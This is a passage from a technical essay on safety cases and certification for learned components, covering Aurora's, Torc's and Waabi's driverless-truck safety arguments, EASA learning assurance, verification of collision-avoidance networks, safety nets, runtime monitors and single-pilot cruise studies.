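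That limit does not apply to a neural network that overlooks a parked car while all the hardware is working. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm and sorts situations by whether they are safe for the system and whether the developer knows about them. Aurora gives the example of a helicopter landing on the highway. Its engineers did not train the truck for this, but they expect the truck to handle it because it can track and avoid objects it cannot identify. The developer's main task is to discover unsafe situations it doesn't know about, then make the system handle them safely or exclude them from the operating domain.

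Nobody can count the situations that nobody has thought of, but statisticians have a way to estimate how often new ones will turn up. Suppose engineers sort *N* unusual encounters into kinds, and *n*₁ of those kinds have occurred exactly once. Then

$$P(\text{next encounter is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

If 20 kinds of encounter have each been seen only once in 50,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 1 in 2,500. This estimate is useful for deciding whether to keep looking, but it does not show whether the new kind will be dangerous, and it no longer holds when the truck moves to a different road.

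ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. For the stopped car, the developer would have to specify which vehicles, positions and lighting the training data must include, check that it does, and explain why good test results should carry over to the road.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), brings these concerns together for a whole vehicle, and its scope includes trucks. ISO published it on 28 April 2025, the same week Aurora began regular driverless deliveries, but it exempts systems that were already in operation or under development. By December 2025, ISO had marked it for revision.

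UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, is the closest thing to a checklist for the safety case itself. Its third edition added trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard sets no maximum crash rate, so two developers could both follow it and accept very different risks. Beuse and Lieu point out that it also omits road tests supervised by a human operator, so Aurora had to write its own claims for them.

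ISO 26262 is due for replacement. A draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* went to ballot in October 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) lists AI among the topics to update and predicts publication in 2027 at the earliest.

### Aurora's framework and the 2025 launch

Of the companies developing self-driving vehicles in 2021, Aurora was the first to publish a framework for its safety cases (Aurora, 2021). The framework's top claim is that "Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora divides this claim into five subclaims, and the table shows how they apply to the stopped car.

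| Aurora's subclaim | What it covers | Possible evidence for the stopped car |
|---|---|---|
| G1, proficient | Normal operation | Tests of detection and braking |
| G2, fail-safe | Faults and failures | Tests in which the main computer fails during the approach |
| G3, continuously improving | Finding and correcting safety problems | An investigation when hard braking becomes more frequent |
| G4, resilient | Misuse and unavoidable events | Tests of whether an attacker could send false commands |
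| G5, trustworthy | The company itself | Records showing that staff can report a near miss without punishment |

The framework is a master list from which Aurora selects the claims that apply to a particular truck, route and way of operating. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving with an operator aboard, almost 500 for driving without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run. Without an operator aboard, some claims no longer apply, such as the claim that only qualified operators can get the keys (Aurora, *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring*, 2021). Other claims become necessary, such as a claim that the truck can stop safely by itself after a sensor fails.

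Each of these claims needs both product evidence and process evidence. Product evidence includes specifications, test plans and results. Process evidence, such as an internal audit, shows that the people who produced those results followed a sound procedure. A perfect test score means little if the testers dropped failed runs without reporting them.

Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* describes how the company closes a claim in its safety case. A team defines what would satisfy the claim and gathers the evidence. Employees called Safety Case Leads then assess that evidence and can demand more before they close the claim. If the truck fails a test, Aurora's Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, can have the problem fixed, reduce the risk or accept it, so a closed safety case may still contain known risks.

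Aurora reported that the safety case for its Dallas–Houston route was 97% complete by the end of October 2024. Aurora's *Progress in 2024* describes the remaining 3% as several abilities on surface streets, rarer kinds of roadworks and a handful of claims about the vehicle. The figure reached 99% in January 2025, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025). Aurora weights the claims but has not published the weights, so outsiders can't tell how important the unfinished 1% was.

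The final decision also covered commercial performance and legal risk. It involved the chief executive and staff from safety, engineering, business, legal and product teams. Aurora (2025) announced the launch on 1 May, after closing its safety case and briefing federal and Texas agencies. It had planned to begin with an empty trailer, then haul customers' loads with one truck, then expand to as many as ten.

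Much of the evidence came from simulation. Aurora simulated thousands of variations on the crash types in a federal classification. It also re-created fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of these, its software could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and Aurora says the software would have prevented all 29. Even so, 29 successes out of 29 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10% in crashes of this kind.

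Aurora's public documents leave out most of what a reviewer would need to judge the argument. The published framework stops at the fourth level of claims, while the evidence supports claims below that level. The safety report describes the kinds of tests but does not give their pass marks or list the risks that the board accepted. Aurora says it has a standard of acceptable performance for each operating domain but does not disclose it. Some secrecy is understandable, since detailed results could help competitors and perhaps attackers, but Beuse and Lieu themselves wrote that every company building this technology should openly share its safety case.

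Even the operating domain is hard to determine from the safety report alone, which does not make clear that the first driverless safety case excluded night driving. The report lists night driving and light to medium rain among the conditions Aurora expected "at launch and as we progress" through 2025. In its February letter, however, the company did not plan to have driving at night and in rain validated until the second half of the year. Aurora extended driverless operation to night-time that July.

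### How Torc and Waabi differ

Torc, a Virginia developer owned by Daimler Truck, organises its safety case around engineering, operation and company culture, which cover much the same ground as Aurora's five subclaims. The important difference is that Torc says it will not deploy driverless trucks until an outside assessor has endorsed its safety case, whereas Aurora hired Edge Case to review its safety case in early 2026, months after its launch. An outside review before launch is better because the assessor can object before anyone is at risk, but Torc has yet to show that it would delay a launch over an objection.

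Waabi has published much less about its safety argument. Its *From closed course to public roads* (2025) reports that the company assessed the design, implementation and operation of its system before running trucks with nobody aboard on a test track in October 2025. Waabi can test the fallback on a track without endangering other drivers, although a track has few of the surprises of a highway. The company also rules out real-time control by remote staff, because networks can lag or fail, so any claim about braking must be true without their help. It fitted the backup systems to its own test trucks because manufacturers' versions had not yet received every approval. It will need to repeat many of its fallback tests when it moves to factory-built trucks.

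### A worked branch: a stopped vehicle at night

A safety case could include the claim that the truck avoids a stopped vehicle in its lane at night. Aurora says 37% of fatal crashes involving large trucks happen at night. The speeds and lidar range below are Aurora's, but the pass marks are illustrative because Aurora has not published its own.

The first step is to work out how far away the truck must detect the vehicle. The hardest case is a truck travelling at its top speed of 75 mph on a slippery road, where it slows at only 2.5 m/s². If the software takes two seconds to recognise the danger, the truck travels 67 metres in that time, another 17 before the brakes take hold, and 225 while braking. Adding a 20-metre margin gives 329 metres, or about 330.

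The second step is to decide how often the truck may fail. Suppose, as before, that it meets a stopped car in its lane once every 10,000 miles and may have a fatal crash in at most 15 of every million encounters. The developer can treat every failure as fatal and divide the 15 among the subclaims, with 5 each for detection and tracking, 3 for braking and 2 for fallback. These limits can be added even if the failures are related, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances. By the 3/*N* rule, showing that a subclaim meets a limit of 5 in a million requires 600,000 encounters without a failure.

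| Subclaim | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The truck detects an unlit stopped vehicle early enough | Night runs on a track, recorded highway encounters and simulation | Detection at 330 m or more, with no failure in 600,000 encounters |
| It recognises that the vehicle is stationary and in its lane | Replaying sensor data through the tracking software | Correct within two seconds and to within half a metre across the road, with no failure in 600,000 encounters |
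| It stops in time | Braking a loaded truck on a wet track, then simulation using the measured brakes | Brakes respond within half a second and the truck stops at least 20 m short, with no failure in a million approaches |
| It still stops if a component fails on the way | Cutting off a sensor, computer or brake circuit during an approach | Backup takes over within half a second, with no collision in 300 tests |

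A reviewer who wanted 95% confidence in all four limits at once, rather than in each separately, would ask for nearly 50% more tests.

Aurora's lidar, which reaches beyond 450 metres, seems to leave at least 120 metres to spare. Transport Topics' *Aurora Begins Nighttime Autonomous Truck Service* reports that the lidar identifies objects in the dark up to 11 seconds sooner than a human driver. A truck at 65 mph travels 319 metres in 11 seconds, so the driver in this comparison would notice the object about 130 metres away, which is plausible with headlights. But 11 seconds is a maximum, and the safety case depends on how the lidar performs in the worst case. At 330 metres, a lidar that takes a reading every tenth of a degree gets only about eight readings from the back of a car, and a black car reflects less light than a white one. The track tests should therefore include dark cars, motorcycles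 and trailers parked sideways.

Tracking a distant car is difficult because it requires precise measurements. If a truck travelling at 75 mph detects a stopped car 330 metres ahead, the car is still 263 metres away two seconds later. To locate the car to within half a metre across the road, the truck must measure its direction to about a tenth of a degree. On a bend, it must also know precisely where the lane goes. A larger error could make a car that is blocking the lane appear to be on the shoulder. The tests should also check that changing an object's label does not erase its tracking history, as it did in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe.

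Changing lanes is often better than braking, but the developer's claim about braking has to hold even when there is no gap in the next lane.

Fallback needs far fewer tests because a fault rarely occurs as the truck approaches a stopped car. If a serious fault occurs once every 1,000 hours and each approach lasts 20 seconds, a fault will occur during about 6 of every million approaches. A backup that works 99% of the time would then fail in only 0.06 of every million, well below the limit of 2. This calculation assumes that the fault is unrelated to the approach, so it would not hold if hard braking could cause a loss of power. At 75 mph, the truck travels 17 metres during the half-second switch to the backup, which fits within the 20-metre margin. If the long-range lidar fails and the other sensors work reliably only to 150 metres, the truck has to slow to 45 mph to be ready for the next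 stopped car.

Physical tests cannot provide most of these numbers. After 300 track runs without a missed car, the developer could rule out only a miss rate above 1%, which is 2,000 times the limit for detection. A truck would have to drive 6 billion highway miles to meet 600,000 stopped cars, so nearly all the encounters have to be simulated. The track runs are mainly used to check the simulator.

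Another vehicle may hide the stopped car, and this doubt would defeat the whole branch even if the truck passed every test. Suppose the truck is following a trailer at 65 mph on a dry road, three seconds or 87 metres behind. The trailer swerves out of the lane when its back is 40 metres from a stopped car, so the car first becomes visible to the truck at 127 metres. If the truck takes the full two seconds to recognise the danger, it hits the car at about 41 mph.

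The developer could resolve the doubt about dry roads by requiring the software to recognise nearby objects within half a second, which would let the truck stop about 8 metres short of the car. On a slippery road, the truck would still hit the car at about 42 mph unless it stayed nearly five and a half seconds behind the trailer, and other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long. The developer would then need to either exclude wet roads from driverless operation, as Aurora did at first with rain, or record in the safety case the remaining risk and who accepted it.

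### What learned driving adds to the argument

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that traditional safety cases rely on engineers knowing in advance what a system will do, and that developers discover much of an AI system's behaviour only after training. Aurora's Verifiable AI partly addresses this problem. Its engineers write firm rules, such as stopping at red lights, and the system learns from expert human drivers how to drive within them. Reviewers can check the rules like any other software. But a rule against driving into an occupied space cannot prevent the truck from hitting a car that its perception network has missed.

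The developer has to show that its data covers the operating domain. Torc compares its simulated training data with what its trucks record on the road, and uses the differences to decide what to collect next. In one example it gives, the simulation has many pickups loaded with wooden planks and the road data has none.

Spreading tests evenly across situations can miss serious faults, so engineers need to know how common each situation is on the road and test the common ones much more. Suppose they divide stopped vehicles into ten types, four kinds of lighting, three of weather, five road shapes and four positions. That makes 2,400 combinations, so 600,000 tests spread evenly would give each one 250. A network that fails 0.1% of the time in one combination has a 78% chance of passing all 250. If one in 2,400 real encounters involves that combination, the fault barely matters. If one in ten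 does, the truck will fail in 100 of every million encounters, 20 times the limit for detection failures.

Engineers also have to show that the simulator is accurate. Torc compares hard braking, swerving and time to collision in simulation with the same measures on the road. These comparisons check how the truck drives, but a simulator can reproduce typical runs accurately and still miss the rare failure that kills someone. If the perception network misses a certain car once in 10,000 real approaches, 300 track runs have only a 3% chance of revealing that failure, so engineers would probably never notice that the simulator leaves it out. Aurora takes most of its perception tests from real recordings while it continues to develop realistic simulated sensors. Recordings avoid errors in the simulated images, but they contain few unlit cars stopped in a lane at night.

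If a retrained network corrects 50 misses but introduces 10 new ones, its overall score improves, but engineers still have to explain all 10 because they may share a cause that is common on the road. Torc updates its safety case as the software changes, and its engineers trace each change to the claims it could affect. A retrained perception network could affect every claim about what the truck detects.

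A test also loses value if engineers keep retraining the network until it passes. Aurora uses recordings of its expert drivers both to train its planner and to test later versions, which is reasonable only if it sets some recordings aside for testing alone. An independent team could hold back a final set of encounters and tell the engineers only whether the network passed.

Some newer driving systems raise a further problem because they also accept instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and text, and produces driving actions and written commentary. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, studied one called SimLingo, which drives a simulated car using only a camera. They examined what could go wrong if each of five functions, such as processing camera images and rejecting dangerous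 instructions, failed during each of nine manoeuvres, such as overtaking and reversing. For instance, a car told to reverse might do so without checking for pedestrians.

Yu and colleagues used this analysis to build two safety case patterns, which are reusable arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system. One supports the claim that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. A conventional hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so they added a list of safe instructions and their expected results. Both patterns divide their claims by manoeuvre because whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation.

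The patterns are a useful start, but the resulting safety case covers a car in a simulator where other road users move at random. The method takes its evidence from the system's existing documents and has no separate step for recording doubts. Yu and colleagues do not cover ambiguous or hostile instructions, which they leave for later work. SimLingo's written commentary may give a stopped car as the reason for braking when something else in the image made the model brake, so a developer should test whether the commentary matches what the model responds to before using it as evidence.

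A driverless truck has no passenger to give it instructions, but remote staff may. Aurora says that its trucks follow a remote suggestion only when they can do so safely, which is close to the claim in the first pattern. That claim needs testing, because a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The second pattern matters too, because a truck that refuses a safe instruction to leave a live lane could cause a crash. In the stopped-car case, the developer could simulate remote staff wrongly telling the truck that the lane ahead is clear, and require the truck to stop every time.

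## Showing that a learned component is fit for an aircraft

Regulators approve conventional flight software largely by checking how engineers developed it. Under DO-178C, the standard that US and European regulators accept for airborne software, engineers write requirements, break them into more detailed ones, then trace every line of code back to a requirement and every requirement forward to a test. The amount of work depends on the harm a failure could do. Software that could cause a catastrophic failure must meet Level A, while Levels B, C and D correspond to hazardous, major and minor failures. DO-178C sets no maximum failure rate at any level and relies on rigorous development to remove mistakes.

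This method does not suit a trained network. The program that runs a network is short and mostly multiplies and adds, so a single test image can exercise nearly every line. Complete test coverage of the code is therefore almost no evidence that the network can recognise a runway. Recognition depends on the numbers set in training, which have no requirements of their own, so the network can miss a runway even when the code does exactly what its engineers specified.

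Developers can still use conventional methods for some learned components. In their study of safety nets, Christensen and colleagues cite projects that applied these methods to learned components up to Level C, including one that classifies runway signs. They say that for higher levels, developers need methods designed for AI.

### Learning assurance and the permitted error rate

EASA calls its method learning assurance. Its *Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) defines this as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and works on data not used to train it. EASA draws the process as a W, which joins two of the V-shaped diagrams that engineers use for conventional development. In the first V, developers write requirements, gather data, train a model and test it. In the second, they transfer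 the finished model to the flight computer and test it again.

The requirements must include a maximum error rate for the network. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives one for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers 15.4 metres a second. If the pilot takes three seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², the aircraft needs 66 metres to stop. The camera has to detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to warn the pilot. In that time the network examines 12 images, and the system raises the alarm if the network finds the sign in at least six.

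A missing alarm is a minor failure because the pilots are still looking out of the window, so the limit is one in 1,000 flight hours. After dividing this among the possible causes and allowing for two signs per flight, Pai gives the network a limit of two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least seven of the 12 is

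$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This equals the limit when *p* is 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which lowers the chance of missing a sign to about one in 20,000. A network that misses one image in ten could therefore be good enough for this job.

But consecutive images of the same sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Suppose glare makes the network miss all 12 images on one approach in ten, and it makes no mistakes on the other nine. It still misses 10% of images, but it now misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai argues that assuming independence is reasonable when setting the requirement, as long as developers then verify the system with realistic, related images. The decisive test is therefore the one on whole approaches. By the 3/*N* rule, showing with 95% confidence that the system stays within the limit would take 15,000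 approaches without a missed sign. Pai's calculation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai plans to add.

### Operating domain and data

The learned component needs its own operating domain, which is more detailed than the aircraft's. For the sign detector, it would include the brightness and contrast of the camera image and the blur caused by vibration. This domain can also be narrower than the aircraft's. The aircraft may taxi in heavy rain even though the developer has only shown that the detector works in light rain. The aircraft therefore needs a way to recognise heavy rain and tell the crew that the detector is off.

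Developers then collect and label data and divide it into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network, the validation set to choose between versions, and the test set to measure the final one. For safety-related uses, EASA does not allow the test set to share any data point with the other two. This rule is too weak on its own for video, because consecutive images are different data points but nearly identical. A better test would use airports that do not appear in the training data at all.

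EASA also asks for data that is complete, covering every part of the operating domain, and representative, covering each part in the right proportion. Developers can check completeness by dividing the domain into small cells and counting the examples in each, but this quickly becomes impractical as conditions are added. Ten conditions with five ranges each make nearly 10 million cells. EASA expects developers to evaluate performance across every pair of conditions, which here means only 1,125 combinations, but these tests could miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions combine.

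Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, tested how well existing simulation data covered the operating domains of two simplified collision-avoidance systems. One system turns the aircraft and the other makes it climb or descend, and each had 1.97 million rows of data. The researchers divided the range of most variables into 100 bins, checked whether each bin contained data, and compared the proportions with a target. One of their measures was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

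$$D = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here *P* is the target share of each bin and *Q* is its share in the data. If half of all encounters should happen at night but only 10% of those in the data do, *D* is 0.51, just above the 0.5 that the researchers treat as a failure.

The data on the height difference between the two aircraft spanned 93% of the range and filled 90% of the bins, but scored 1.04. Most of the data came from encounters within 500 feet, while the target spread across 2,800 feet in either direction. A developer who checked only how many bins were filled would probably have thought the data nearly good enough.

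However, Stefani and colleagues chose the targets by judgement, without records of real flights. They acknowledge that real encounters tend to involve small height differences, so the targets may be less realistic than the data. They also checked each variable separately, which cannot reveal missing combinations. Most importantly, this kind of check covers the test data and not the network's answers, so a network could get every encounter in a perfectly balanced test set wrong.

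### Training, generalisation and robustness

Developers have to record how they trained the network, including its structure, its settings and the random numbers it started from, and show that they can repeat the training. EASA will not yet accept a component that keeps learning in service, because it would no longer behave as it did when the developer tested it.

They must also put a limit on how much worse the network could perform on new data than on its training data. One approach uses the complexity of the model. With *N* training examples and a model family of complexity *d* (its VC dimension), the gap between the two error rates is, with probability 1 − *δ*, less than

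$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

For *d* of one million and 10 million training images, the formula allows a gap of 55 percentage points, which is useless. Bringing it down to 1.2 points would take about 84 billion images. EASA accepts that such bounds are usually too loose for neural networks and allows developers to use a large separate test set instead. The number of test images required then depends only on the precision and confidence wanted:

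$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images would put the measured miss rate within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, with 99.9% confidence. Because images from one approach are similar, the developer might need nearly that many separate approaches. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test set, so a test using only images from dry airports would provide no assurance about snow.

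Developers therefore test the network's limits separately. They add sensor noise to see whether small changes alter its answers, test it in fog and snow and on images from outside the operating domain, and search for inputs that fool it. If they find a weakness and retrain, they may need a new test set.

### Moving the model to the flight computer

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one. The converted network can give different answers, because the two machines may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, and because developers may store the numbers less precisely to save memory.

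*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide how much a trained model's output may change when the model is converted into the finished component. The allowed change is the error limit for the finished component minus the trained model's own error. For a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, the strictest of eight accuracy measures allowed the output to change by at most 0.008. On a processor designed for embedded systems, the largest change across 4,288 test samples was 0.0000007, more than 10,000 times smaller than the limit. A version using ordinary 16-bit numbers also passed, but one using 12-bit integers failed because its output changed by 0.02.

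Conversion is therefore manageable for small networks like this one. But Valot and colleagues checked only the inputs in their test set and left a proof covering other inputs to future work. An exact copy also reproduces every mistake the original network makes.

Larger networks may need special chips, whose software is harder to check. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, found that the standard compiler for one such chip transforms a network in so many ways that engineers struggle to trace the result back to the original. They wrote a simpler compiler that saves its output at each step for reviewers to inspect. So far they have used it to run a small image-recognition network in simulators of the chip. EASA says that graphics processors, which many AI developers use, will need separate guidance.

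Once the model runs on the flight computer, developers repeat the performance, noise and bad-weather tests there, connect the real sensors, and test the whole system against its original requirements. They also review the process to confirm that the test data covered the operating domain and that they explained every discrepancy. Conventional standards, including DO-178C, still apply to the code that runs the network.

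### Why a second channel may not be enough

Aircraft designers often protect against failures by installing two channels, either of which can do the job. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But if a share *β* of each channel's failures comes from a cause that affects both, and each channel fails with probability *p* per hour, the chance that both fail is

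$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | Once in 50 million hours |
| 1% | About once in a million hours |
| 10% | About once in 100,000 hours |

The pair would be reliable enough for a function whose failure is classed as hazardous, where the limit is one failure in 10 million hours, if the channels shared no causes of failure. With 1% of failures shared, it is reliable enough only for a function whose failure is classed as major, which is less severe. A third channel would not help if the same causes affected it too. Making each channel ten times more reliable, with 1% of failures still shared, would only just bring the pair to the hazardous limit.

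For two networks, 1% may well be optimistic, and it would be hard to verify. By the 3/*N* rule, a developer would need to observe about 300 failures of one channel, none of them shared by the other, to show that no more than 1% are shared. At one failure in 10,000 hours, that would take about 3 million flight hours.

In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes develop independent channels to a lower assurance level than one channel would need on its own. EASA's *Concept Paper Issue 2* rules out this reduction for learned components until there is more experience with them.

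### Proving properties of collision-avoidance networks

Testing checks individual inputs, but formal verification can prove that a network behaves correctly across a range of them. Researchers have worked most on networks that compress the tables of ACAS X, the planned collision-avoidance system, because these networks are small and have few inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft.

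Each node in these networks passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the set of nodes that output zero is fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to analyse. A network with 300 nodes has about 10⁹⁰ possible sets, so a solver has to rule out large groups of them at once. In 2017 Katz and colleagues did this with a program called Reluplex, checking ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, the version for drones. One property was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never outputs an advisory of no conflict.

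Reluplex showed that such proofs are possible for small networks. But its computing time can grow exponentially with network size, so in practice it can check only limited regions of the inputs. Christensen and colleagues report that a later comparison of verification tools for collision avoidance found none that could both settle every case and handle large networks.

A proof also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. The network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them describes, or when the sensors report the wrong position. Writing down the property is harder for a network that uses camera images, because nobody can mathematically define every image that contains a runway. Engineers can prove that slightly brightening a particular image will not change the network's answer, but this does not show that the network will recognise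 the runway at another airport.

### Safety nets

A safety net, the combination of a network and stored corrections described earlier, avoids the need to prove that the network is always right. The aircraft checks the stored corrections first.

In 2021, Damour and colleagues built a horizontal collision avoidance system that combined a neural network with stored answers from the original tables. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network agreed with the tables throughout each box. Where the tools could not confirm agreement, the researchers stored the original answer. The two best networks agreed with the tables about 95% and 96% of the time, and the stored exceptions took up less than 200 kilobytes. The researchers fixed the speeds of both aircraft to make the problem manageable.

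Christensen and colleagues checked every point on a grid, about 2 million for a simplified horizontal system and 36 million for a vertical one. Their final networks got 99.65% and 97.77% of these right, and tables supplied the correct answers for the rest. The horizontal system needed about 5 megabytes and the vertical one 223 megabytes, so both would fit in a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes. On a workstation, each answer took less than a ten-thousandth of a second, while ACAS X updates its advice once a second.

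The researchers compared every answer at these points with the correct one, which is stronger evidence for those points than any statistical test. But a real encounter will usually fall between points, where the system uses the nearest point, whereas the original tables blend the surrounding values. The boxes in the 2021 design do not have this gap.

The safety net could also become too large. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full vertical system would have about 32 times as many points as their simplified version. If the network made mistakes at the same rate, the safety net would need about 7 gigabytes. They expect more compact storage could shrink the simplified version to 20 megabytes, but 32 times that is 640 megabytes, still more than 512 megabytes.

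Safety nets require a known correct answer for every input, and they do not correct errors in the original table. They cannot work for a runway camera because there are too many possible images to know the correct answer for each. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

### Runtime monitors

A camera system therefore needs a runtime monitor to catch errors during flight. EASA requires developers to plan for monitoring the component's performance and its operating domain, including detecting unfamiliar inputs.

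Monitors are useful, but they must catch almost every error to make an unreliable network safe. Together, the three monitors that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images caught half of the errors. If a network is dangerously wrong once in 10,000 hours and its monitor catches half of the errors, the aircraft still receives bad guidance once in 20,000 hours. To meet the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the monitor could miss only one error in 100,000. A developer would have to see it catch 300,000 errors without a miss to be 95% confident of that.

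Monitors that use other sensors have a better chance of catching wrong answers. But making any monitor more sensitive also makes it reject more correct answers, and each rejection leaves the aircraft without guidance from the camera. The developer has to show that a pilot or another system can take over in time.

### What regulators and industry have published

*Concept Paper Issue 2* is guidance, not law, and EASA describes it as a first set of objectives. EASA may still refer to it when setting out what an applicant must show for a particular project. EASA will initially accept learned components only at Levels C and D, and those trained on unlabelled data only at Level D.

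This excludes the most safety-critical uses. By Balduzzi and colleagues' ratings, Daedalean's camera landing system could qualify when it advises a pilot but not when the aircraft lands itself.

The next step towards binding rules was NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, in which EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications, which remain a proposal, would first cover the areas of aviation that the Act identifies and are designed to extend to others. EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. It had probably not appeared by September 2026, since EASA did not include it in the list of recent AI work it prepared for a conference that month.

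In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper. It adds symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning is harder to test against labelled examples, because whether an action was right can depend on what happens later. The draft also covers Level 3 AI, including operations where the human is remote or absent. Christensen and colleagues note that the draft splits the limit on generalisation into one that developers estimate beforehand and one they verify afterwards. Comments closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA still offered only the proposed version.

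A joint industry committee, whose members include regulators, is writing a more detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It follows the same W-shaped process and adds a precise description of the trained model, which engineers use as the specification for the flight version. According to Valot and colleagues, the 2025 draft covered only models that finish learning before they enter service, and only major and minor failures. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming. Once it is published, developers can rely on it for approval only if regulators accept it.

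The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that continues to learn in service, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses and building on industry standards. It sets out principles and plans but creates no requirements, and it lacks the step-by-step objectives of EASA's paper. At a follow-up FAA technical meeting in November 2024, the industry committee presented a joint test case with the agency. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described both regulators' guidance on certifying AI as initial.

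## Deciding whether a human must stay on board

Wrong guidance from Daedalean's camera landing system is a major failure if a pilot is watching the runway and a catastrophic one if nobody is. Removing the human therefore raises the reliability required of everything else on the vehicle. Before claiming that automation can replace a person, a developer has to identify everything the person did, including tasks not listed in any procedure.

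### What the human contributes

| Contribution | In an airliner | In a truck | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking | One pilot checks the altitude the other has selected | A safety driver checks the software's driving | A separate program that checks each action |
| Noticing that something is wrong | Smelling smoke, or seeing a colleague become confused | Feeling a tyre fail or a load shift | A sensor for each kind of problem |
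| Improvising | Landing without the normal controls | Following a police officer's shouted directions | Software that can handle situations nobody specified |
| Physical tasks | Fighting a fire | Setting out warning triangles, checking the load | Extra equipment, or staff who drive out to the truck |

Cross-checking is the easiest of these to automate when the right action is known in advance, and improvising is the hardest. In 1989 an engine of United Airlines flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the crew with no way to move the flight controls and no procedure to follow. An off-duty instructor who happened to be aboard worked the throttles, and the crew steered to Sioux City, Iowa, by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

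Truck drivers' physical tasks are more routine. US rules generally require a driver to check the load within the first 50 miles, and then every 150 miles or three hours, whichever comes first. Drivers of sealed trailers are exempt, so driverless trucks can skip this check most easily when they haul sealed freight.

### EASA's study of flying the cruise with one pilot

On long flights, airlines carry one or two extra pilots so the crew can take turns sleeping. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for a different arrangement, in which two pilots would take off and land together but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO.

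EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether flying with one pilot on duty could be as safe as flying with two. The researchers consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*). *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, June 2025) brings the results together.

Their risk framework covers 25 scenarios, grouped under four tasks: coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path and dealing with emergencies. For each scenario, the researchers compared what two pilots do now with what one could do while the other slept. If fuel is leaking, for example, one pilot now works through the procedure while the other checks each step. A pilot alone would need an aircraft system to check them.

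European rules already let one pilot fly alone while the other naps in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then takes 20 minutes to wake up properly. But the manufacturers were considering periods of 120 to 150 minutes, and the researchers ran two simulator experiments based on those longer times.

| | A350 experiment | A320 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | Nine, each flying two scenarios | Five, each flying one |
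| Pilot flying alone | Usually a first officer | The captain |
| Resting pilot | Awake, outside the simulator | Allowed to sleep in the cockpit |
| Time alone | Cut short by an emergency | 150 minutes for two crews, 67 for three |
| Emergency | A sick passenger in one scenario, two hydraulic failures in the other | An airport closure, then an engine fire |

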